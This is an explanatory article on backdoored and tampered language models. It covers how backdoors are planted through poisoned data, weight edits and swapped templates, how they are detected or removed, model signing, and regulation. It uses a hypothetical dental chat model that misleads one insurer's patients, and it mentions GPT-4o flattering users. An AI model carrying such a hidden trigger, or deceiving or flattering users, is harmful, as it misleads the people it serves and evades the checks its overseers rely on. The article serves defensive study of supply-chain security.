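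Tanveer tried a simplified version of the memory test on two altered copies of a Llama model. One had learned its backdoor from poisoned examples and produced the attacker's sentence in 31 of 39 outputs, though never the trigger. The other had a backdoor made by editing weights directly, and neither its trigger nor its target appeared in any of its 39 outputs. An attacker who edits weights directly may leave no poisoned examples for the model to remember, which could explain the difference. This result comes from a single edited model, though, and another kind of edit gave different results.

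### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest test of detection methods came from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen. The programme later moved from image classifiers to language models. Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026.

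They name trigger reconstruction as probably the most successful approach. It gave acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. These are the best scores for trigger reconstruction in five of the rounds they list:

| Models scanned | Round | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Text classifiers | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Models that classify network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
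| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

AUC measures how well a detector ranks a collection of models, not how often it errs. A firm with one model needs to know whether that model's score is high enough to reject it. TrojAI therefore also measured cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. Lower is better, and a detector that gave every model a 50% probability of having a backdoor would get 0.69. In one round of image classifiers, a team's detector had an AUC of 0.71, better than guessing, but a cross-entropy of 6.19. A firm relying on that detector's probabilities would have done much worse than one that assumed 50% for every model.

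The programme's other main approach was weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the investigator has a set of similar models known to be clean or backdoored. In large models, a backdoor's traces are too faint to distinguish from the rest of the weights.

#### Weaker backdoors

The perfect score for language models came from a test with strong backdoors, where each backdoored model had to do what the attacker wanted on more than 95% of triggered inputs. Reese and colleagues later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 language models that had missed this threshold. The detectors' performance varied widely, and at worst was about as good as guessing.

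A detector's score on strong backdoors doesn't show whether it can find weak ones, which matters for anyone who scans a model after fine-tuning it. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning cut the backdoors' success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, well below the level at which the detectors had got perfect scores. Weak backdoors aren't always harder to find, though. In an earlier TrojAI round on question answering, most detectors did almost as well on weak backdoors as on strong ones, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05.

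Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and traditional detection methods obsolete for them. Their warning concerns triggers such as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. BAIT, the scanner that won the test with an AUC of 1.00, looks for a fixed sentence, so its result does not contradict the warning.

#### Natural trojans

TrojAI's teams also kept finding triggers that nobody had planted. A classifier trained on images in which cows mostly appear on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this as if it were a backdoor. Some object detectors trained on clean data misidentified things more than half the time when a program added a suitable patch to the images.

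A reconstructed trigger is therefore not proof of an attack. One team reduced such false alarms in image classifiers by checking whether the trigger merely contained features that normally distinguish the two categories. Suppose Alex and Brian differ only in their noses. If a patch makes the classifier label Alex as Brian by giving him Brian's nose, the patch is a natural feature rather than a backdoor. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%. But the check needs clean examples of each category, and a chat model has no fixed categories to compare.

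### Inspecting internal activity

Investigators can also examine the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that Wen and colleagues used to look for the trigger condition in each layer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which probes detected, with an AUC above 0.99, when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Some of the probes were trained only on general pairs of contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger.

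In TrojAI's language models, probe results depended on where the attacker had placed the unwanted text in the training examples. Probes reached an average AUC of 0.998 when the text came immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when it came anywhere later in the answer.

These scores are of limited use for deciding whether to accept a model. A probe may not need the trigger during training, but it can react only when the model is processing an input that sets off the backdoor. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same limit with attention, since backdoored models paid unusual attention to the trigger but their attention looked normal on ordinary inputs. An engineer who tests the dental model on letters that never mention the small insurer would see normal activity as well as normal letters. Probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use,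 when the trigger may appear.

Other researchers try to identify the parts of a backdoor inside the model. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a team at Inria Paris trained models with one billion and eight billion weights to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's numbers into many separate "features", each active only on certain inputs. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off certain other features stopped the change of language, so finding the part of a model that detects a trigger does not necessarily show an investigator what to remove.

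The team knew the trigger from the start, as Wen and colleagues had in their study. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to find unknown triggers that are defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. The researchers looked for changes inside the model that would produce the hidden behaviour, then tried to work out what those changes represented. They reconstructed the triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

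### Comparison with a trusted copy

Tanveer's altered Phi-2 shows that a model's behaviour and its weights can give very different evidence of tampering. It differs from the original in 6,092 weights, about 0.0002% of the total.

Tanveer also compared the two copies' full sets of next-token probabilities on the eight prompts where they always agreed on the most likely token. The average KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical, was 0.000015. For comparison, it was 0.0566 between two copies of GPT-2, an older and smaller model, after the same fine-tuning with different random numbers.

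The tampering did show up in the altered Phi-2's weights. A program measured how far each row in the model's tables of weights had moved from the original, and flagged any row whose distance was more than 3 standard deviations above the average. The largest was 226 standard deviations above. The program flagged both of the tables that had been changed, while another check, which looks for changes that follow a simple mathematical pattern, flagged only one.

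Of six altered models that Tanveer compared with their originals, only Phi-2's predictions stayed within the study's limit of 0.01 for KL divergence. The altered Phi-4-mini became so erratic that its perplexity on the same prompts rose from about 33 to nearly 10,900, which almost any test would reveal. With only eight prompts, the comparison shows that a short test can miss a backdoor, but not that the altered Phi-2 would match the original in long answers or on other subjects.

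Comparing weights is decisive only when two copies should be identical. In that case the size of the difference hardly matters, and a checksum from a trusted source would have revealed it more cheaply. The method has more trouble with the models that most people share on hubs, which differ from the original because someone has fine-tuned them. Tanveer tested three altered versions of one Llama model:

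| What was done to the model | Largest deviation | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit that added a backdoor | 20.43 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on poisoned examples | 14.64 | Yes |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 14.08 | Yes |

The harmless version looked almost the same as the poisoned one, so a large change in the weights is not evidence of bad intent. The experiment included only one harmless model, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate.

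### What "suspicious" means for a buyer

Tanveer's scanner can also work without a trusted copy, as most buyers would have to. It inserts rare tokens into prompts, checks the model's internal activity and looks through the answers for anything resembling an action, such as a request to start a program. It never carries these requests out. It then labels the model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". On 22 models it gave these verdicts:

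| | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a backdoor | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

None of the 22 models was labelled "clean", so a buyer who accepted only models with that label would have rejected them all. A buyer who rejected only models labelled "backdoored" would have accepted all 17 clean models and one of the five with a backdoor. The clean models drew suspicion because rare tokens can also make a model without a backdoor behave oddly.

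In theory, a "clean" verdict still lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor. Suppose that one model in 100 has a backdoor and that the scanner catches 80% of them, as it did here. Among 100,000 models, it would call 200 backdoored models and all 99,000 unaffected ones clean. The chance that a model called clean has a backdoor would be about 0.2%, down from 1% before the scan. But catching four out of five is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 28%. At that rate, the chance would fall only to about 0.7%.

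Even these figures may overstate how well the scanner works, because Tanveer refined its rules on the same models and some of the five were versions of one altered Llama. The list of five does not include the altered Phi-2, so the success of the weight comparison does not show how the scanner would have labelled that model.

A "backdoored" verdict is much more useful, because it comes with an input that the buyer can try. For one Llama model, the scanner found six tokens that each made the model output a request to open the calculator. An engineer can repeat the test in a minute without having to trust the scanner's statistics.

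However, the scanner gives its strongest verdict only when it finds an action. It labeled another model only "suspicious", even though the backdoor worked, because the hidden output was ordinary text. The dental model's misleading letter contains no action either, so the scanner would probably give that model the same label as an honest model.

### Proofs that some backdoors can't be found

Better scanners might close some of these gaps, but theorists have shown that no scanner can close all of them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two kinds of result. Both rest on cryptographic assumptions and concern efficient tests, meaning those whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows.

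If secure digital signatures exist, as most of modern cryptography assumes, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier that a tester can't feasibly detect without reading the weights. The altered classifier misbehaves only on inputs that carry a valid signature made with the attacker's secret key. A tester may query both the original and the altered copy as often as time allows, but would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which they differ.

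The other result holds even if the tester has the weights and the training data, but it covers far fewer models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for random Fourier features, a method that sets a model's first stage at random and trains only the last, and for a simple network with one hidden layer of random weights. The attacker replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern, then trains the model as usual. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. For random Fourier features, the problem is "continuous learning with errors", which is related to the lattice problems behind some newer encryption. For the simple network, it is a version of sparse principal component analysis, the task of finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data.

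*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023), which concerns finding poisoned examples in training data, argues that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without assumptions about what the data should look like. Suppose the dental model's training letters nearly always tell patients of one insurer to wait another year. An attacker may have planted those letters, or the insurer may pay for a check-up only every second year. The letters and the resulting model could be identical in both cases. Goldwasser's proofs depend on the tester's limited computing power, but here no amount of computing would help because the tester lacks the information to tell the two cases apart.

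### Replies to the proofs

Khaddaj and colleagues argued that detecting a backdoor always requires an assumption, so researchers should state the one they make. They assumed that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and used this to build a detection method with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee doesn't hold if the backdoor is weaker than some natural feature. TrojAI's results on weak backdoors suggest that this is a practical concern, although the TrojAI detectors examined models rather than training data.

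The proofs also don't rule out detecting tampering by comparing a model with a trusted copy. An attacker can make an altered classifier answer like the original on every input a tester could find, but the altered file will still differ from the original. A firm that downloads a known release can therefore detect a substitution, however well the backdoor is hidden, but not a backdoor that was already in the release.

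The proofs establish what a skilled attacker could build, and the stronger proof does not cover the deep networks behind today's chat models. They rule out a general guarantee that an efficient test will find every backdoor, but they do not show that ordinary backdoors are undetectable. Microsoft's scanner found 41 of the 47 ordinary backdoors in its test.

#### Removal without detection

A further reply is that a user may not need to find a backdoor to get rid of it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues developed this idea in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). The simplest case is a model that is supposed to compute a linear function f, for which

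f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. To get the answer for x, the user picks r at random, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts. The model never receives x itself, so a trigger in x does not reach it intact. If the model is wrong on 1% of such random inputs, each subtraction gives the right answer at least 98% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the median makes an error very unlikely.

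The user doesn't need the weights and never learns whether there was a backdoor. But the correct answers must follow a known mathematical structure, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The guarantee doesn't extend to the dental model because nobody can add a random number to a patient's e-mail and subtract its effect from the reply.

Researchers have methods for weakening or removing backdoors in language models, but these come without guarantees. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues deliberately add new backdoors to a suspect model. They observed that the unknown backdoor and the new ones cluster in the model's internal representations, so fine-tuning the model to ignore the known triggers also weakens the unknown backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* mentions that training a model against disturbances to its internal activity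 improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. Reese and colleagues caution that after any such treatment, defenders can't be certain that no backdoor remains.

### Choosing tests for a particular model

For the dental software firm, the coverage of existing scanners is a more immediate problem than the proofs. Its backdoor responds to an ordinary company name and produces a different letter each time. BAIT searches for one fixed sentence, Microsoft's published tests check for repeated replies or insecure code, and Tanveer's scanner checks for actions. All of them could miss this backdoor even if they work as their makers describe.

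The firm can design tests around what its product is for, which a general scanner can't do. An engineer could take 20 typical patient messages and send each one to the model 200 times, changing only the insurer's name. A program could then compare the 4,000 letters and flag any insurer whose patients get different advice. This would catch the backdoor because someone at the firm thought to vary the insurer, but it would miss a backdoor that depended on the patient's street.

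## Preventing tampering, limiting harm and repairing a model

Since no scanner can rule out every backdoor in a model, organisations also need to make tampering harder and limit the damage when it succeeds. Each defence covers only some attack routes. The developer that trains the model is responsible for the earliest defences.

### Protecting weights and training runs

A developer that runs a model for its customers can keep a fingerprint of the version it approved and check the running copy against it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating this check periodically, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They also recommend requiring more than one person to authorise each release, and logging who approved it and which tests were run. These measures would make it hard for a lone insider, or a thief with one stolen login, to swap the finished model for another.

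These controls work less well during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no approved version to compare them with. The developer could save the weights, data and settings at each step for auditors, but Banerjee and Aarne expect storage to become a bottleneck. For a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each, 100,000 training steps would produce about 14 million gigabytes of weights alone. Saving every thousandth step would cut this to 14,000 gigabytes, but auditors could not see what happened between saves.

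An intruder who can change the weights may also be able to change the log. Write-once storage prevents this, because nobody can edit or delete a record after saving it. After an attack, the developer can use the log to find out when the tampering began and which saved copies of the model predate it, although the log doesn't stop the attack itself.

Developers need similar limits on their hub accounts. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog*, companies on its enterprise plan have been able to create service accounts since June 2026. These belong to the organisation instead of an employee, and their tokens cover only what one automated task needs. A thief can't use a token for reading models to replace one, but a stolen token for publishing models is as dangerous as before.

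### Checking training data

Access controls don't help when the developer downloads poisoned text from the web. For datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, Vassilev and colleagues recommend that the publisher also provide a cryptographic hash (a checksum) of the content, so the downloader can check that nothing has changed. This defeats an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces its pages. The check will still pass if the content was already poisoned when the publisher calculated the hash.

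Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record the address and date of every web document, which model generated each synthetic example, and every change they make to the data. If someone later finds a poisoned document, the developer can use these records to look up what else came from the same source, although the records don't identify poisoned documents by themselves.

Filters are meant to remove poisoned documents before training. To show how accurate a filter would have to be, Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model with five trillion weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents. If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor, as in Souly's experiments, the attacker has to submit 250,000 for 250 to get through, which is still only about 0.0003% of the training data.

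They conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters let through enough poison to compromise a model. But in the same example, the filter multiplies the attacker's work by a thousand. At the rate Graf's team estimated for comments on web pages, an attacker would have to post on about 190 million pages instead of 190,000, and a campaign of that size would be much harder to hide.

The filter's mistakes on clean text may be the harder problem. If it wrongly removed 1% of the data in this example, the developer would lose a trillion tokens. The 99.9% figure is also based on the assumption that the attacker doesn't know how the filter works and can't write documents to get past it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore suggest keeping the filters secret and dividing the work among separate teams, though they admit that this slows work down and concentrates power in the few who know the whole system.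 They also suggest planting known bad documents from time to time. If the filter misses them, someone may have tampered with it.

### Signing a release

Once a model is finished, it has to reach users unchanged. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a signature format designed for this by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Signing and checking a model takes five steps:

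1. The publisher's software calculates a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. It puts the file names and hashes in a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature separately, so the model's own files stay as they are.
4. The user's software checks that the signature is valid and comes from the publisher the user expects.
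5. It recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

The manifest matters because attackers can alter files other than the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack through templates and auxiliary files where the publisher had signed only part of the release, such as the weights. The signature remained valid because it did not cover the altered files. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would have prevented the attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this, according to the study.

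A signing key that lasts for years gives thieves plenty of time to steal it. Sigstore, an open signing system, instead issues a certificate that expires quickly and is tied to the signer's online identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which the model hub Kaggle signed each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's account, and recorded the signing in a public log. Someone who stole an account could still sign a model, but the real owner could find the entry in the log. An attacker with a look-alike account could also produce valid signatures, so users still have to check the signer's account name.

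*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model when training ends as well as at publication, because an insider could change it in between. It also recommends checking the signature just before loading the model, not only after downloading it. Users who do this no longer have to trust the hub, because the check would fail if the hub had changed the model.

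#### Signed records of how a model came about

A developer can also sign claims about a model. CoSAI distinguishes claims that the files are the ones the developer produced (integrity) from claims about the data and process the developer used (provenance). A third kind covers any other property, such as a test score. With signed provenance claims, the dental software firm could trace its chat model back to a base model and a list of datasets.

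The signature shows who made a claim, not whether it is true. CoSAI expects users to decide whom to trust and to stop trusting anyone they catch making a false claim. This deters dishonest publishers who want to keep their reputation, but it doesn't protect against a poisoned dataset that the developer believes is clean, because the developer will honestly sign a record that includes it.

Two proposals from 2026 would extend these records. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif notes that existing lists of a model's components offer no cryptographic verification. He proposes linking signed records from the training data through to each output. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a gate that would block a model's release unless its signed records met the organisation's rules. It is a position paper with a plan for testing the gate,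 so nobody yet knows how well the gate would work.

#### How many people sign and check

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) concludes that publishers have begun to sign models in earnest, but that the people who run the models mostly have to set up signature checks themselves.

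A signature protects only the people who check it, and few seem to do so. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied how open-source projects use models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. They looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files from 817 projects and found no provenance checks. Their method finds common habits, so it could miss a few careful projects, but the result suggests that checking is unusual.

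#### Compressed copies

The developer's signature doesn't cover a compressed copy made by a volunteer. The volunteer could sign the copy, but this would prove only who made it, not that compression was the only change to the original.

An outsider could check whether a compressed model was made from the original by compressing the original in the same way and comparing the results bit for bit. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained weights. None recorded everything needed for this check. None described the build environment, such as the compiler settings used to build the compression program, and the GGUF format has no field for it. By comparison, the Debian Linux project can rebuild over 96% of its packages exactly.

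Liu and Tsai did, however, manage to reproduce some copies. They tried eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. After working out two details missing from the model pages, they reproduced seven files exactly on one common type of processor and five on another. They also found a compiler setting that made all their test machines produce identical files, with almost no loss of quality. Most of the problem is therefore poor record-keeping, which volunteers and the makers of compression tools could fix.

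Accepting a near match would be much less safe. Liu and Tsai found that harmless differences between build environments could hide random changes to about 0.2% of the weights. That is roughly a thousand times the share that Tanveer changed to put a backdoor in Phi-2. Even an exact match can't reveal a problem that was already in the original weights.

### Fixed versions and hub scans

*LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of bad habits in programs that use language models, recommends requesting a fixed version of a model and recording which one. The software for *ASCENT* (2026), a study of how language models handle long texts, also requests a fixed version of each model, then recalculates the hashes of the weights before loading them and stops if they don't match.

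Keeping a model at a fixed version guards against later takeovers of abandoned names and developers' accounts. It would also have protected early users in the case Düzgün found, where the attacker swapped the chat templates after uploading the models. But it doesn't help if the model was bad from the start, and users have to install the developer's corrections by hand.

Hub scans miss altered weights, and even a correct warning on a model's page does little to protect software that already loads the model automatically. Of the 16,977 flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, 3,757 appeared in the code of at least one open-source project. One of them, which classifies text as positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads, and other people had fine-tuned 24 models from it. These figures aren't counts of victims, because many flags mean only that a file could run code, not that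 anyone has used it in an attack. But they show that scanning should be paired with a way to warn people who have already built on a model.

### Choosing a model and limiting what it can do

The engineer at the dental software firm can avoid look-alike accounts by following the link from the developer's own website. She can then choose the safetensors format and refuse any model that needs custom code to run. She would lose few options, since Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in only 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. They also found that the number of such repositories surged when developers released leading open models, so new designs may need custom code more often.

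Anyone who loads pre-trained models also has to keep the loading software up to date. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in Hugging Face's library for image generators that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it, despite the safeguard against custom code. Loading new models on an isolated machine first would limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

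None of this protects the firm from a backdoor in weights that the real developer published. For that case, the most useful advice comes from Vassilev and colleagues, who recommend treating a model as an untrusted component. The firm could let its model read only the record of the patient who wrote, and let it save drafts but not send them. An ordinary program could look up when the patient's next check-up is due and block any draft that gives a later date. It would stop the misleading letter whatever the trigger was, because it checks the advice and not the model. But it would miss harmful advice on any subject the programmer hadn't thought to check.

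Another option is to have a model from a different developer review the drafts. Banerjee and Aarne suggest this for government offices, which could buy from several companies and use each one's models to check the others' work. This check fails if both models have the same backdoor, which could happen if they were built from the same base model or trained on the same poisoned web pages.

### Repairing a model

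The simplest repair is to restore a version from before the attack. A developer that hosts its own model can do this for all users at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025. When outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the old one. Nobody had tampered with that model, but the same step would work after an attack. OpenAI couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because it doesn't control other people's copies.

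Starting again from the genuine original model is manageable for the dental software firm if it kept its training examples. RAND still rates the consequences of model manipulation as high, partly because replacing models and verifying them again is disruptive.

If poisoned pre-training data leaves no clean version of the model, the developer has to find the poisoned documents, remove them and start training again, which Banerjee and Aarne say would be "financially catastrophic" for a leading AI company. If the developer missed enough of the documents, the new model would have the same backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne also say that methods for tracing a behaviour to particular training examples are underdeveloped.

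#### Fine-tuning and pruning

Fine-tuning on clean data is far cheaper. One security company spent less than $50 training a model to act against its users, and the computing time for a repair of similar size should cost about the same. But in 2025 and 2026 experiments by Cui's, Wen's and Zhan's teams, clean fine-tuning left some backdoors working less than a tenth of the time and others almost unaffected.

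All three teams were adapting a model to new work, not trying to remove a backdoor, so a deliberate repair might do better. An owner who knows the trigger can train the model on examples that pair it with correct answers, which teaches the model to ignore it. Otherwise, the owner has to rely on the side effects of other training, or on methods such as adding new backdoors and removing them in the hope that the unknown one goes too. Training against guessed triggers can backfire, as it sometimes did in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments.

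Pruning removes the parts of the network that seem to carry the backdoor, usually by setting their weights to zero. The owner has to find the right parts first, and the Inria team found that the parts that detect a trigger may not be the ones that control the behaviour. The owner also has to remove enough to disable the backdoor without damaging the model's other abilities.

#### Checking that the repair worked

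After any of these treatments, the owner needs to check whether the backdoor is gone. If the trigger is known, the owner can test it directly, but even if 300 prompts containing the trigger all produce normal responses, the backdoor could still work 1% of the time. The attacker may also have planted a second backdoor with a different trigger.

If the trigger is unknown, the owner can't measure how often the backdoor works before or after the repair. Ordinary test scores don't help either. A scanner might help, but a partial repair leaves a weak backdoor, and some of the best scanners proved unreliable on weak backdoors. The scanner could therefore stop flagging the model while the backdoor still worked occasionally.

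Restoring a trusted version avoids most of this uncertainty, because a checksum can confirm that the restored file is the right one. The owner still has to be sure that the version is older than the attack, which is why it is important to keep logs and saved copies long before an attack happens.

### What governments ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components (model poisoning). The Act doesn't specify which measures are enough, leaving that to technical standards such as the draft prEN 18282. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit decisions and many medical devices, but might not include a program that drafts a dental practice's e-mails.

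The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Firms should check the Act's current text for the date that applies to them. Since August 2025, a separate article has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect those models and their physical infrastructure.

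American guidance is mostly voluntary. NIST's taxonomy states that it creates no legal requirements, and the National Security Agency and its allies recommend signatures, checksums and repeated tests for AI supply chains. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to do more, and make three proposals that directly concern tampering.

The most ambitious proposal is a programme of mock attacks. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies, while private specialists would try to poison models on separate test systems. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team simulated attacks on military networks with publicly available tools. Its success led to the creation of what became US Cyber Command. The programme would start with one or two volunteer companies and could become compulsory in its third year for developers with large federal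 contracts. Its main gap is web poisoning, since Banerjee and Aarne aren't sure how to test realistically whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive into the finished model.

They also want NIST to write voluntary security standards with three levels. The lowest would protect against about ten skilled attackers with up to $1 million, and the highest against a thousand people with nearly $1 billion and several years to work. They concede that the higher levels need technology that doesn't exist yet.

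Finally, they propose a centre where AI developers, data centre operators and security agencies would warn one another about attacks. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan already calls for a similar centre, but it would serve the critical industries that use AI rather than the companies that build it. Developers would also need legal protection, because sharing details of poisoning attacks with competitors might otherwise break antitrust law.

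These proposals are meant for the makers of the most advanced models. They would do little for a small firm that downloads a tampered copy from a hub. That firm's protection depends more on whether hubs make signing and checking automatic. Nvidia already signs its own models and could influence this through its purchase of Hugging Face, which Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could*.

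### Do open weights make tampering easier?

Publishing a model's weights helps people inspect it. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Probes, comparisons with a trusted copy and Microsoft's scanner all require the weights. A customer who uses a hosted model can only send it prompts and otherwise has to trust the developer's checks.

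Publishing a model also gives attackers something to alter. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that people can modify a downloaded model with little outside oversight. Casper and colleagues add that open models often pass through many hands before they reach a user, and anyone along the way could add a backdoor. In July 2026, Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face labeled as having had their safeguards removed. Most of these aren't hijacked, since the uploaders say what they changed. But the attackers behind the five malicious models found in November used the same kind of label, and malicious models are easy to hide among so many honestly labeled ones.

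Supporters and critics of open weights are partly talking about different attacks. Keeping weights private makes it much harder to pass off an altered copy as the original, because the public has no genuine copy to alter. It doesn't stop poisoned web text or a dishonest employee from compromising the model, and it gives outsiders less chance of finding out if that happens. The case for openness is stronger for those attacks, but outsiders may need the training data as well as the weights, as the unresolved claim about DeepSeek R1 shows.
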